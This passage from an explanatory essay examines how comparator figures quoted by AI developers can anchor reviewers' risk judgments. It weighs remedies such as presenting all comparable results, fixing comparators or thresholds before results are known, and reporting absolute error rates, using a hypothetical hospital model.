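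Opposing numbers also may not have equal influence. In the meta-analysis, plaintiffs' demands had an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations compared with no anchor, while defendants' counteroffers had an average effect of 0.24. The second estimate is based on only four results, and the true effect could be zero. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's sentencing experiment, the two sides had roughly equal influence, but individual sentences were less predictable when the demands were far apart.

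A balanced pair of reference numbers can mislead when the true value lies outside their range. Suppose a developer quotes an error rate of 2% for an earlier model and a critic quotes 4% for another. Both figures come from a test that left out emergency patients, and the new model's true rate in ordinary use is 6%. A reviewer who had correctly estimated 6% but then gives each quoted figure a weight of 0.2 will lower the estimate to 4.8%. The reviewer may also assume that, because the two sides disagree, the true rate lies between their figures.

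Overseers of AI systems also can't count on an opponent to counter a developer's number with another. A defence lawyer can propose any sum, but a critic who wants to answer with a true number needs test results, and the developer may be the only one who has them.

### Showing all the comparators

The overseer could instead ask for every comparable result. In the hospital example, the five earlier models had error rates of 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 2.5% and 8%. The reviewer would have estimated the new model's rate at 3% and accepted no more than 2%. As before, suppose the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the quoted figure and the limit moves a third of the way:

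| Figure the reviewer sees | Value | Estimate | Highest acceptable rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8% | 3.5% | 4.0% | Approve |
| Midpoint of highest and lowest | 4.75% | 3.2% | 2.9% | Reject |
| Mean | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | Reject |
| Median | 2% | 2.9% | 2.0% | Reject |

Only the highest figure gets the model approved. A reviewer who hears the most extreme figure from each side might settle on the midpoint, which is still more than twice the median. Opposing extremes cancel out only when the full set of figures is roughly symmetrical.

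The median isn't always the best summary. Ignoring the 8% is sensible if it came from an obsolete model, but if one model in five fails badly for reasons nobody understands, the median leaves out something the reviewer needs to know. Showing all five figures with the median marked would avoid that problem but take longer to read.

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a full set of reference numbers. Only two results in Bystranowski and colleagues' meta-analysis involved several other numbers, too few to show whether additional numbers weaken the main anchor. Information about awards in comparable cases made mock jurors' awards less erratic, even when the researchers had slanted the selection of cases, but it could also shift the awards.

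A full set also depends on who decides what belongs in it. A developer that picks three of the five models can control the median, as a company can with a small peer group for executive pay. Someone without a stake in the result could choose instead. Records of share offerings suggest that this would change the list, since banks' own analysts named cheaper comparable companies a few months after the sale. Those records don't show whether a neutral list would have improved investors' decisions. A neutral party may also know less about the systems and choose poor matches, though *Communicating with Anecdotes* showed that a less informed source can be more useful than an expert with different aims.

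### Rules that fix the comparison in advance

An overseer can also require a developer to name the comparator before anyone knows the results. In clinical trials, researchers commonly specify the comparison treatment and the main outcome in a protocol before the trial begins. When planning an audit, auditors similarly decide how large an error would matter, although they can revise the figure later. These practices show that such rules are workable, but they are not tests of whether the rules reduce anchoring. Even under such a rule, a drug company can commit in advance to a comparison with a weak rival treatment.

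Some financial rules require a comparison but let companies or funds choose what to compare themselves with. Publishing their peer groups didn't stop US companies from slanting their pay comparisons, and investment funds could still switch to easier benchmarks. A ban on switching would have prevented the funds' changes, but not a self-serving first choice.

Fixed comparators already exist in some AI rules. Anthropic has used a named earlier model to decide when a new one needs a sabotage risk report, and the EU's Code of Practice sets conditions for a reference model. Nobody has shown that either rule improves reviewers' judgments.

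Fixed comparators can become outdated. Suppose a hospital requires any new model to make fewer errors than a reference model with an 8% error rate. Five years later, the best available model has an error rate of 1%, but a new model with a 5% rate still passes. The overseer could update the comparator on a fixed timetable, before seeing results for the next model. But if each update uses the latest approved model, small increases in risk can accumulate, so the overseer would also need to consider the original figure.

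*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute figures, and a rule could also require them alongside relative ones. The hospital would then report that the new model makes 3 errors in every 100 cases and 62.5% fewer errors than the old one. This would stop a flattering comparison from hiding how many patients the errors affect, but the comparison may still influence people. In Eulenberg and Frey's experiment, participants always saw each fund's actual returns, and a weak benchmark still made them invest about 7% more.

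Setting the threshold before seeing results is a more direct way to keep a comparator from changing what reviewers will accept. If the hospital reviewer must apply a written limit of 2%, the older model's 8% can raise the reviewer's estimate to 3.5% but can't raise the limit to 4%. The limit itself may still act as an anchor, as damage caps did when they raised some awards. Interested parties can also quote favourable comparators to the people who write the limit, who may know even less about the system than the reviewer.

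A threshold set too early may also be wrong. Trials might show that most of a model's errors are harmless, or that a few are far more dangerous than expected. The overseer then needs a way to change the threshold, but most of the protection is lost if the developer can change it after seeing the results. One compromise is to have someone other than the developer approve the change, and to publish what the decision would be under both the old and new thresholds.
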